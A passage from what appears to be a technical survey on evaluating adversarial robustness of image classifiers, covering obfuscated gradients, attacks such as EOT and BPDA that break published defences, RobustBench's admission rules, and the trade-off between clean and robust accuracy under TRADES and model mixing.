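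A gradient can also be correct and still useless. In the k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) defence of Xiao and colleagues, each layer keeps its $k$ largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, and the network's prediction jumps. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the top logits along a random direction and found repeated jumps within a change of 0.1%. The gradient describes only the short stretch between two jumps, so they averaged it over $M=20{,}000$ noisy copies of the image at every step:

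$$\hat g(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_j,y),\qquad \delta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\quad \sigma=8/255.$$

After 100 such steps, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with k-WTA had 0.16% robust accuracy, compared with the 50.0% that Xiao and colleagues had claimed. The attack needs two million gradients per image, about a thousand times as many iterations as AutoAttack, but this doesn't count in the defence's favour. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model shouldn't cap the attacker's computation at a convenient figure, because a model that takes ten times longer to break is no more robust.

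### Random networks

Some defences draw random numbers every time they classify an image. They may drop random units, resize the image by a random amount or add noise. One gradient then describes only one draw, and the next draw may point elsewhere. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $n$ draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y).$$

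The error of an average over $n$ draws shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so 20 draws reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. A few draws are often enough. Stochastic activation pruning, a 2018 defence, switches off random units in each layer. Dhillon and colleagues, who proposed it, had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step, corrected a numerical instability, and reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Xie and colleagues defended an ImageNet network by randomly resizing and padding its input images, and called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the network's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

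Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous, since a network can classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Tramèr and colleagues tested a random classifier by Li and colleagues that got even an unmodified test image wrong on 5% to 10% of attempts, so an attacker who may submit an image repeatedly will eventually get an error without changing it. Athalye and colleagues applied a much stricter rule to stochastic activation pruning, counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy was still below 10%. A report on a random network therefore has to state how many times each image is run and what rule determines whether it counts as correctly classified.

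Averaging gradients doesn't help if the attack optimizes the wrong objective. Roth and colleagues built a detector that rejects an image if random noise changes its logits in a suspicious way. Their own attacks on it using PGD with EOT had little success. Tramèr and colleagues explain that PGD pushes the network to an abnormally high confidence in the wrong class, which the detector picks up whether or not the gradients are averaged. They instead tried to match the logits of the attacked image $x'$ to those of an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class, by minimizing $\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The new objective reduced it to 17%, and adding EOT reduced it to 0%.

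This history matters for what seems to be the highest robust accuracy listed for CIFAR-10, 82.6% under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, a page that collects results from papers, lists it for a randomized network with 92.26% clean accuracy. The network comes from *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021). Each layer's units are arranged in small blocks. The units in a block compete, and only the winner, which is drawn at random, passes on its output. The network is also adversarially trained against PGD.

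If the 82.6% were right, a network from 2021 would be more than 8 points ahead of Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 record. But the design combines random draws with a competition between units that resembles k-WTA, so an attacker probably needs far more averaging than usual. The listing gives neither the budget nor the version of AutoAttack, and the standard version doesn't average over draws. No independent re-evaluation seems to have appeared. Because the attack may have failed, the figure shouldn't count as a record until one does.

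### Long computations and purification

Other defences run a long loop before they classify. Backpropagation has to pass through every iteration, as if the loop were an extremely deep network, so the gradient may vanish or explode. The main defences of this kind use adversarial purification, in which a generative model first changes the image to look more like ordinary data, to try to remove the attack.

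PixelDefend, published by Song and colleagues in 2018, searches near the input for an image to which its generative model assigns a higher probability. They reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues avoided backpropagating through the purifier. They ran it on the forward pass and used the identity function on the backward pass, since a purified image is close to the original. This attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

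A second way around the loop is to search only among images that the purifier leaves unchanged. The attacker writes the image as $x=h(z)$, with $h$ chosen so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$ for the purifier $g$, and searches over $z$. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest one that its generator can produce. They found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged. The real purifier altered them slightly, which made the attack fail. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

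Newer purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which remove noise from an image over many steps. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) is the standard example. Because these defences are iterative and random, a thorough attack has to differentiate through the denoising steps and average over random draws. With 100 denoising steps and 20 draws, one PGD step takes 2,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion model. Evaluators are then tempted to use fewer denoising steps or draws, and either change can raise the measured robust accuracy.

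In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a masked autoencoder, a network that reconstructs hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Its attention weights measure how much each visible patch contributes to a hidden one. Dou and colleagues found that adversarial changes disturb these weights, giving high importance to distant and dissimilar patches, and make the reconstruction much worse. Their purifier changes the image to reduce the disturbance. They claim state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, and say they tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence.

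The claim depends on how strong those adaptive attacks were. Dou and colleagues show the disturbed attention on images from standard attacks, which were not designed to avoid disturbing it. An attacker who knows the purifier can look for changes that fool the classifier but leave the attention weights almost unchanged, much as Tramèr and colleagues matched logits to get past a detector. The purifier also runs an optimization for each image, which brings back the problem of long loops. A purification score is therefore hard to interpret unless the authors state whether the attack targeted the purifier and classifier together, how it got gradients through the purifier, and how many draws it averaged.

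### Three re-evaluations of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly, each within the threat model its inventors had chosen. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The other kept 15% at about half that budget, close to the 16% its inventors had claimed.

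Researchers responded by testing against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all with an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one. The researchers behind twelve of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those behind the thirteenth didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues picked each defence to illustrate a different idea, so their result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But they report on every defence they initially selected, so they didn't drop any that survived.

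Many of these failures happened because a defence's inventors reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. They stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the full defence and put most of their effort into the loss. A good loss is consistent, meaning that a higher value always gives a stronger attack. PGD's usual loss isn't consistent against Roth and colleagues' detector, because the adversarial images that the model misclassifies most confidently are the easiest to detect. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

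In 2020, Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 models with AutoAttack, an automated set of four attacks. For 13 models, robust accuracy was more than 10 points lower than the original papers had reported, and for 8 of those it was more than 30 points lower. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized networks. They averaged gradients over 20 draws in three tests and attacked without averaging in the other six, where the randomness had little influence. Robust accuracy fell in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. It fell from 47.6% to 9.9% for one network by Grathwohl and colleagues. On the 49 models, targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. The robust accuracy it measured was at most 12 points above that found by the best attack on the same model, while the gap for APGD with cross-entropy reached 89 points.

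A fixed set of attacks catches most of the large errors, even when the evaluator knows nothing about the defence, but it can still overestimate robustness. AutoAttack reduced one k-WTA network's accuracy to 18.50%, far below the 52.4% that Xiao and colleagues had reported. When Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Anyone who publishes an unusual design should run AutoAttack first and then an attack built for that design.

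### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can also arise in an ordinary network with no random or gradient-blocking steps. Researchers often replace the many-step attack in adversarial training with FGSM to save computation. Partway through such a run, the network may suddenly lose its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network shows the result, with 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

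Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights more often, and found that within 100 batches PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone watching only clean and FGSM accuracy would have thought training was going well.

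The FGSM direction had stopped being useful. Pan measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD, which is 1 if they agree and 0 if they are unrelated. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00 over the same 100 batches, and after that the network was in effect training on harmless changes. Weak iterative attacks did not reveal the collapse either. PGD with three steps of 2/255 gave a robust accuracy of 86% on weights that a ten-step attack broke. Three such steps can change a pixel value by at most 6 levels, which is less than the budget.

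There are two recent explanations. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, start from the observation that the collapse is common in training against ℓ∞ attacks, whereas their ℓ2 training stayed stable. They suspect a mismatch between the gradient and the FGSM step. FGSM moves all $d=3{,}072$ values by the full budget, even if the gradient is large for only a few of them. They measure the effective number of values in the gradient as

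$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}\right)^2,$$

where the ℓ1 norm in the numerator is the sum of the absolute entries. The cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step is then $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$. If the gradient is spread evenly over all values, the cosine is 1. If almost all of it sits in 100 equal entries, the cosine is about 0.18, and FGSM mostly moves values that hardly matter. Their remedy changes the norm of the training attack, moving it closer to ℓ2 when the gradient is concentrated.

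Pan looks at the weights instead. Pan kept a running average of the weights during training, and the averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan argues that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not bring them back. Pan's fix is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops sharply. Combined with a modified loss, this prevented the collapse in all of Pan's runs and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

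The two accounts may well be compatible, since one concerns gradients in the image and the other concerns movement of the weights. Pan's account has a gap, because the reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where Pan measured the drift. The average eventually drifts there too. The reset works only with the modified loss, and half of the runs with that loss still collapsed without the reset. Whatever the cause, a network trained on one-step attacks needs to be tested with a many-step attack, because its FGSM score is worthless as evidence of robustness.

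### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench avoids many of these problems by excluding the models that cause them. Croce and colleagues set three conditions for its leaderboard in the 2021 version of their paper:

- The model's gradients with respect to the image are in general not zero.
- The model gives the same output every time it receives the same image.
- The model runs no optimization loop when it classifies.

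These conditions rule out most of the defences in this section, including thermometer encoding, random networks and purifiers that optimize the image. A new entry also needs a public paper and weights shared with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without its weights, marked as unverified.

The case for the conditions is that no standard test works well on the excluded models. Each needs its own attack, which takes an expert a lot of time, and two experts may produce attacks of very different strength. Croce and colleagues prefer reliable scores for some defences to dubious scores for all. They also say that the excluded kinds of defence often make gradient-based attacks harder without much improving robustness.

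The drawback of excluding a defence is that the leaderboard can't show whether it works. Croce and colleagues concede that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and that randomness can improve robustness, and they promise to lift the conditions if reliable standard tests appear. Until then, someone who invents a good purifier can't get it listed, and readers may assume the best listed model is the best there is. The exclusions matter because RobustBench is still the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

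The three conditions don't guarantee a correct score either. k-WTA satisfies them all because its gradients are nonzero, even though they are useless to an attack. After that case, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks. They also invite outside researchers to attack the listed models, and the leaderboard shows the lower figure when one of them beats AutoAttack. With these additions, the conditions seem reasonable for a public ranking. If a defence doesn't meet them, an AutoAttack score reported by its inventors is poor evidence that it is strong, though it may still be.

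### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a failing attack, which are the first five rows below. The remaining rows follow from the cases above and in the previous section.

| Observation | Why something is wrong | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does | Many steps should achieve at least as much as one | Another loss or step size; more restarts |
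| A black-box attack beats the white-box one | A white-box attacker can run the same black-box attack | Square Attack with restarts; gradients averaged over noisy copies |
| Random sampling finds adversarial images where PGD finds none | Following the gradient should beat guessing | BPDA; averaged gradients |
| Accuracy stays well above zero at a huge budget | With no limit on the change, any image can become any other | Check the gradients and the loss |
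| A much larger budget barely lowers accuracy | The larger ball contains the smaller one and much more | Plot accuracy against the budget |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | The search has not finished | Continue until the figure settles |
| Robust accuracy is higher than clean accuracy | The ball includes the unmodified image | Count every image that the model gets wrong without an attack |
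| Most gradient entries are exactly zero | PGD has no direction to follow | Rescale the logits; use a margin loss |

One check is to run the attack with a huge perturbation budget. At 128/255, the attack can turn every image the same uniform grey, so it has failed if accuracy stays above 10% on CIFAR-10 or about 20% on SVHN.

Twenty steps of PGD lower the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network more than FGSM or Square Attack does, as expected if PGD is working.

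A model can pass these tests and still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs may not cover every case. Such checks nevertheless became a requirement in papers on random defences, according to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022). In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues built a defence that passes all five tests, although its apparent robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients.

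The tests also depend on the strength of the attacks used in them. *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) presents a random network with 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that averages 80 draws, and uses the list to argue that its gradients are not obfuscated. For the black-box comparison, the paper notes that PGD is stronger than attacks that change one or two pixels. Almost any PGD attack would pass that test, including one that has largely failed. Square Attack, with many restarts and its objective averaged over draws, would have been a much harder comparison.

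## Reporting clean accuracy beside robust accuracy

Even when the attack works, robust accuracy is hard to interpret without clean accuracy. Suppose two networks both score 50% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and one classifies 52% of the unmodified images correctly while the other classifies 95% correctly. Most users would want the second network, because most images that reach a classifier are unmodified, but robust accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

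Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, so it keeps 79% of its correct answers under attack. A network with 80% clean accuracy would have to keep 92% of its correct answers to reach the same robust accuracy.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier "robust" at an image if it gives the same answer everywhere in the ball of allowed changes, and "astute" if that answer is also correct. A classifier that always answers "cat" is robust at every CIFAR-10 image but astute at only 10% of them. Robust accuracy, as benchmarks use the term, is the share of images at which the classifier is astute.

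Such a constant classifier can even have the best possible robust accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1. For an attack budget of 0.1, the interval is divided into ten bands of width 0.1, whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every band correctly has 100% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 0% because the attacker can always move an input into a neighbouring band. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy.

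### Splitting the robust error

An image that counts against robust accuracy is either one that the network gets wrong without any attack or one that it gets right until the attack changes the answer. If $C$ is clean accuracy and $R$ is robust accuracy, then

$$1-R=(1-C)+(C-R).$$

Zhang and colleagues call the first term on the right the natural error and the second the boundary error, after the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. An image contributes to the boundary error if the network classifies it correctly but the attacker can move it across that boundary.

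For the network with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, the split is

$$26.29=6.32+19.97.$$

Of the 2,629 test images that count as failures, the network misclassifies 632 without an attack and the other 1,997 only under AutoAttack, so about three quarters of its robust error comes from the attack. The table compares the network with three other classifiers. Values are in percent, except in the last column. The second is hypothetical, and the third is the undefended network on RobustBench's 2020 list.

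| Classifier | Clean | Robust | Clean error | Lost to the attack | Share of correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 6.32 | 19.97 | 79% |
| Hypothetical network | 80.00 | 68.00 | 20.00 | 12.00 | 85% |
| No defence | 94.78 | 0.00 | 5.22 | 94.78 | 0% |
| Constant answer | 10.00 | 10.00 | 90.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

The last column shows why attack success rates are an unreliable measure of a defence. Papers often define the success rate as the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify, which is $(C-R)/C$. The hypothetical network gets more of the 10,000 test images wrong than Bartoldson and colleagues' network does, 1,368 more without an attack and 571 more under attack. Yet the attack success rate against it is lower, at 15% compared with 21%, partly because it has fewer correct answers to lose. The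 constant classifier gets a perfect score by this measure.

An attack's "success rate" also depends on which images are counted. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it could be 21.3% of the images classified correctly before the attack, 19.97% of all images, or 26.29% if it counts every wrong answer after the attack. Success rates are useful for comparing several attacks on one network, because the clean accuracy is the same for each attack.

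A stronger attack can raise only the second term of the split, 19.97, because the measured loss to the attack is a lower bound on the true loss. The clean error, 6.32, is a simple count that doesn't depend on the attack.

### TRADES and the weight β

Developers can trade one score for the other during training, so a high value of either one is weak evidence of a better method. The most common tool for this is TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from the split above. It gives each part of the error its own term in the loss:

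$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\,L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unmodified image. In the second, $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's class probabilities for $x$, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_j p_j\log(p_j/q_j)$, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The second term therefore penalizes the network for changing its class probabilities within the ball. Zhang and colleagues write the weight of this term as $1/\lambda$, and most later papers use β.

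The second term doesn't contain the correct label $y$, and a constant classifier makes it zero, so only the first term trains the network to answer correctly. In the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the network has to predict the correct label on the attacked image instead. Because the second term needs no labels, it also works on unlabelled images. *Robust self-training* uses unlabelled images in this way, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version with TRADES in which an ordinary network's predictions replace the missing labels.

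A two-class example shows how β works. Suppose a confident network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the unmodified image and 0.60 on the attacked one, while a cautious network gives it 0.70 and 0.55. Both networks classify both images correctly.

| | Cross-entropy | KL penalty | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident network | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
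| Cautious network | 0.357 | 0.047 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The confident network has the lower training loss when β = 1, but the cautious one does when β = 6. A large β makes the network's probabilities change slowly as the image changes. This moves the decision boundary away from many training images, but also makes the network worse at separating similar-looking classes.

To find $\delta$ during training, Zhang and colleagues use ten PGD steps on the KL penalty. The search can't start at the image itself, where the penalty is zero and so is its gradient, so they first add a little random noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. Six of the results, in percent, are:

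| β | Clean | Robust | Clean error | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 8.69 | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 12.09 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 12.99 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 14.78 | 37.00 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 17.10 | 32.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 18.28 | 31.08 |

As β grows, each further gain in robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, robust accuracy rises by about 4.2 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. The gain is 1.1 points between β = 1 and β = 5, and only 0.3 points between β = 4 and β = 5. A wider network, the WideResNet-34-10, went from 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1 to 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. These robust accuracies were measured with PGD, not AutoAttack.

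The best β depends on the network and the training data. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer, an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images. Their AutoAttack results at 8/255 look quite different:

| β | Clean | Robust | Clean error | Lost to the attack |
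|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21 | 71.22 | 4.79 | 23.99 |
| 3 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 5.65 | 23.04 |
| 4 | 94.07 | 71.06 | 5.93 | 23.01 |
| 5 | 93.39 | 70.98 | 6.61 | 22.41 |
| 6 | 93.07 | 70.69 | 6.93 | 22.38 |

Here β = 2 gives higher clean and robust accuracy than 4, 5 or 6. Only the choice between 2 and 3 is a tradeoff, since 3 lowers clean accuracy by 0.86 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.09 points, or nine test images. Wu and colleagues chose 3 for their main results. Earlier work on WideResNets had found 5 best, and Bartoldson and colleagues also used 5. Copying a published β to a new architecture may therefore give lower clean and robust accuracy than another value would.

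### Is the trade-off inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether robustness has to reduce clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a task where it does. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of $d$ weak features equals $\eta y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

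Each weak feature is almost useless by itself, but their average predicts the label well. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a budget of $2\eta=0.06$ can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class, which changes the mean of the average to $-0.03y$ and makes its sign correct 0.1% of the time.

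No cleverer classifier gets around this. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature, here 0.95. To see why, take an attacked example of class +1 whose strong feature is correct. Its strong feature points to +1, while its weak features look like those of class −1. An unattacked example of class −1 looks the same if its strong feature happens to be wrong, which is true of 5% of examples. A classifier with 1% clean error can answer "+1" on at most a fifth of these. It therefore survives at most a fifth of the attacks on examples with a correct strong feature, which are 95% of the data, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the bound rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both scores.

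More data doesn't help in this example, because the conflict is in the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that ordinary image classifiers also get some of their accuracy from weak patterns that an attacker can reverse, and that robust training stops them from using those patterns.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples because it changes the correct answer. If the strong feature already indicates the wrong class and the attacker reverses the weak ones, every feature indicates that class, and it is hard to count the classifier's prediction as an error.

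Yang and colleagues object that real images don't resemble the example. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. Between training images, the smallest distance was 0.212 (54 pixel levels) for CIFAR-10 and 0.094 (24 levels) for SVHN, after they removed three SVHN images with contradictory labels or heavy noise. A budget of 8 levels around each of two images covers at most 16 levels, which is less than either gap.

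If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a perfect classifier exists. It gives each input the label of the nearest image. An attack that moves an image by up to $r$ leaves it within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other, so the label stays correct. On the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ could be as large as 27 levels. The toy examples of Tsipras and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues have no such gap between classes.

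This argument shows only that a robust classifier exists. Constructing the one in the proof requires every possible image of every class, while a real classifier is trained on 50,000 examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks where a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists and a simple learning method always reaches 100% clean accuracy, and argues that even this doesn't guarantee that the robust classifier can be learned from the data. Measured distances between 60,000 photographs are also weak evidence about the images in between. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images within 8/255 of the original no longer look like their original class to people, even though the nearest photograph of another class is much further away.

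Still, Yang and colleagues have good evidence that limited data explains much of the loss of clean accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of the training images correctly without an attack and about 93% under ten-step PGD. On the test images, it classified 83.51% and 43.51% correctly. The network was both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on but failed to generalize. Dropout, a standard method against overfitting that switches off random units during training, raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%.

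Synthetic images had an even larger effect in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Their vision transformer scored 77.16% clean and 56.85% robust under 40-step PGD when trained on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, and 94.40% and 73.77% when trained on a mix with 90% synthetic images. Both scores rose by about 17 points. Other networks probably gain less, because vision transformers overfit small datasets particularly easily.

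Tsipras and colleagues had found, seemingly to the contrary, that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. They compared each robust network with an ordinary one trained on the same number of images, and ordinary networks also improve with more data. A robust network's clean accuracy can therefore rise with more data while falling further behind the ordinary network's.

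Other papers attribute the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to the definition of robustness or to the architecture. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) argues that the problem is the usual definition, which requires a model to give the same label everywhere in the ball, even where the true label becomes less certain. The paper proposes that the model should instead follow the true label probabilities as the image changes. AutoAttack scores, however, still use one fixed label per image. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) looks at the network's last layer. The usual kind of last layer reacts strongly to small differences in the network's internal features, which helps it separate similar classes but also helps an attacker. A layer that measures Euclidean distance to a typical example of each class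 reacts less, which makes it harder to attack but worse at separating similar classes.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the evidence suggests that most of the clean accuracy lost in early work was due to too little data and poor training settings. Nobody has shown that the remaining few points can be recovered, and the existence proof doesn't show it either.

### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

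A developer can also improve the balance without any training, by running an ordinary network and a robust one side by side. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities of the two:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1.$$

They first round the ordinary network's output to probability 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest. Under attack, the network often gives wrong answers with extremely high confidence, and rounding stops these from counting more than correct ones.

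When the two networks disagree, the mixture predicts the robust network's class only if the robust network gives that class a probability more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ higher than it gives the ordinary network's class. With $\alpha=0.6$, the required margin is 0.67. Suppose the ordinary network classifies an unmodified image of a cat as "cat", while the robust one gives 45% to "dog" and 35% to "cat". The margin is only 0.10, so the mixture predicts "cat". Now suppose an attack makes the ordinary network predict "dog", while the robust one gives 85% to "cat" and 5% to "dog". The margin is 0.80, so the mixture predicts "cat". At $\alpha=0.5$, the required margin would be 1, so the mixture would always predict the ordinary network's class.

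The method works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues increase this difference in confidence with a nonlinear transformation of the robust network's logits. The transformation has three parameters, which they tune for clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy at a chosen level.

On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. A 2023 network by Peng and colleagues, which led the leaderboard before Bartoldson and colleagues' work, has 93.27% and 71.07%. The tradeoff was much better on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy relative to the best unmixed network. The mixture runs two networks for every image. Its rounding step blocks gradients, which could make a standard white-box attack fail, so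 Bai and colleagues used adaptive attacks that get around the rounding, as well as AutoAttack.

A user can change the balance of such a mixture after training, so a paper could report clean accuracy at one setting and robust accuracy at another. The two scores would then describe different classifiers. Both scores have to come from the same weights and settings.

### The cost compared with an ordinary network

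A clean accuracy of 87% is low, since ordinary networks get well over 95%. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, calculates this difference for every adversarially robust model in RobustBench's lists. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%.

| Ordinary model used for comparison | Its clean accuracy | Mean gap of the robust models |
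|---|---|---|
| Best on record | 99.50% | 12.01 points |
| Median on record | 98.90% | 11.41 points |
| Same or similar architecture (96 models) | 96.00% (median) | 7.59 points |
| Same architecture only (41 models) | 96.00% (median) | 7.92 points |

The gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and the best ordinary model is the accuracy a user gives up by choosing the robust one. This gap reflects both adversarial training and differences in architecture, since the best ordinary models often use a different architecture. The gap between models with the same architecture is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to the training method, which appears from the table to be roughly two thirds of the total.

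The matching is imperfect because *VanillaBench* found no published clean accuracy for the exact architecture of 55 of the 96 models and used a related architecture as a proxy. For the popular WideResNet-70-16, it used the 95.34% of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which is lower than the 96.00% listed for the WideResNet-28-10. A fully trained WideResNet-70-16 would probably do better than 95.34%, so the proxy likely understates how much clean accuracy some of the strongest models lose. The proxies seem to matter little on average, because the gap is only 0.33 points larger without them.

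The other figures also have limitations. The ordinary models come from a trimmed list on the Papers with Code website with only 20 to 22 entries for the CIFAR datasets, so adding or removing one entry can shift the median. About a quarter of the robust models used extra data. *VanillaBench* also reports that MixedNUTS has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model, at 4.27 points. This implies a clean accuracy of 95.23%, but Bai and colleagues' own results list 95.19% for MixedNUTS and 95.23% for an earlier mixing method.

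The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. The mean clean accuracy of newly published robust models was 84.56% in 2020, 93.16% in 2023 and 91.42% in 2024. The ten most robust models average 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary model.

Authors can avoid proxies by training an ordinary network themselves. Zhang and colleagues did this with the WideResNet-34-10 and got 95.29% clean accuracy. Their TRADES networks scored 6.65 points lower at β = 1 and 10.37 points lower at β = 6. Authors need only one extra training run to report this difference, and that run doesn't include the computationally intensive attack.

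### Comparing two models on both scores

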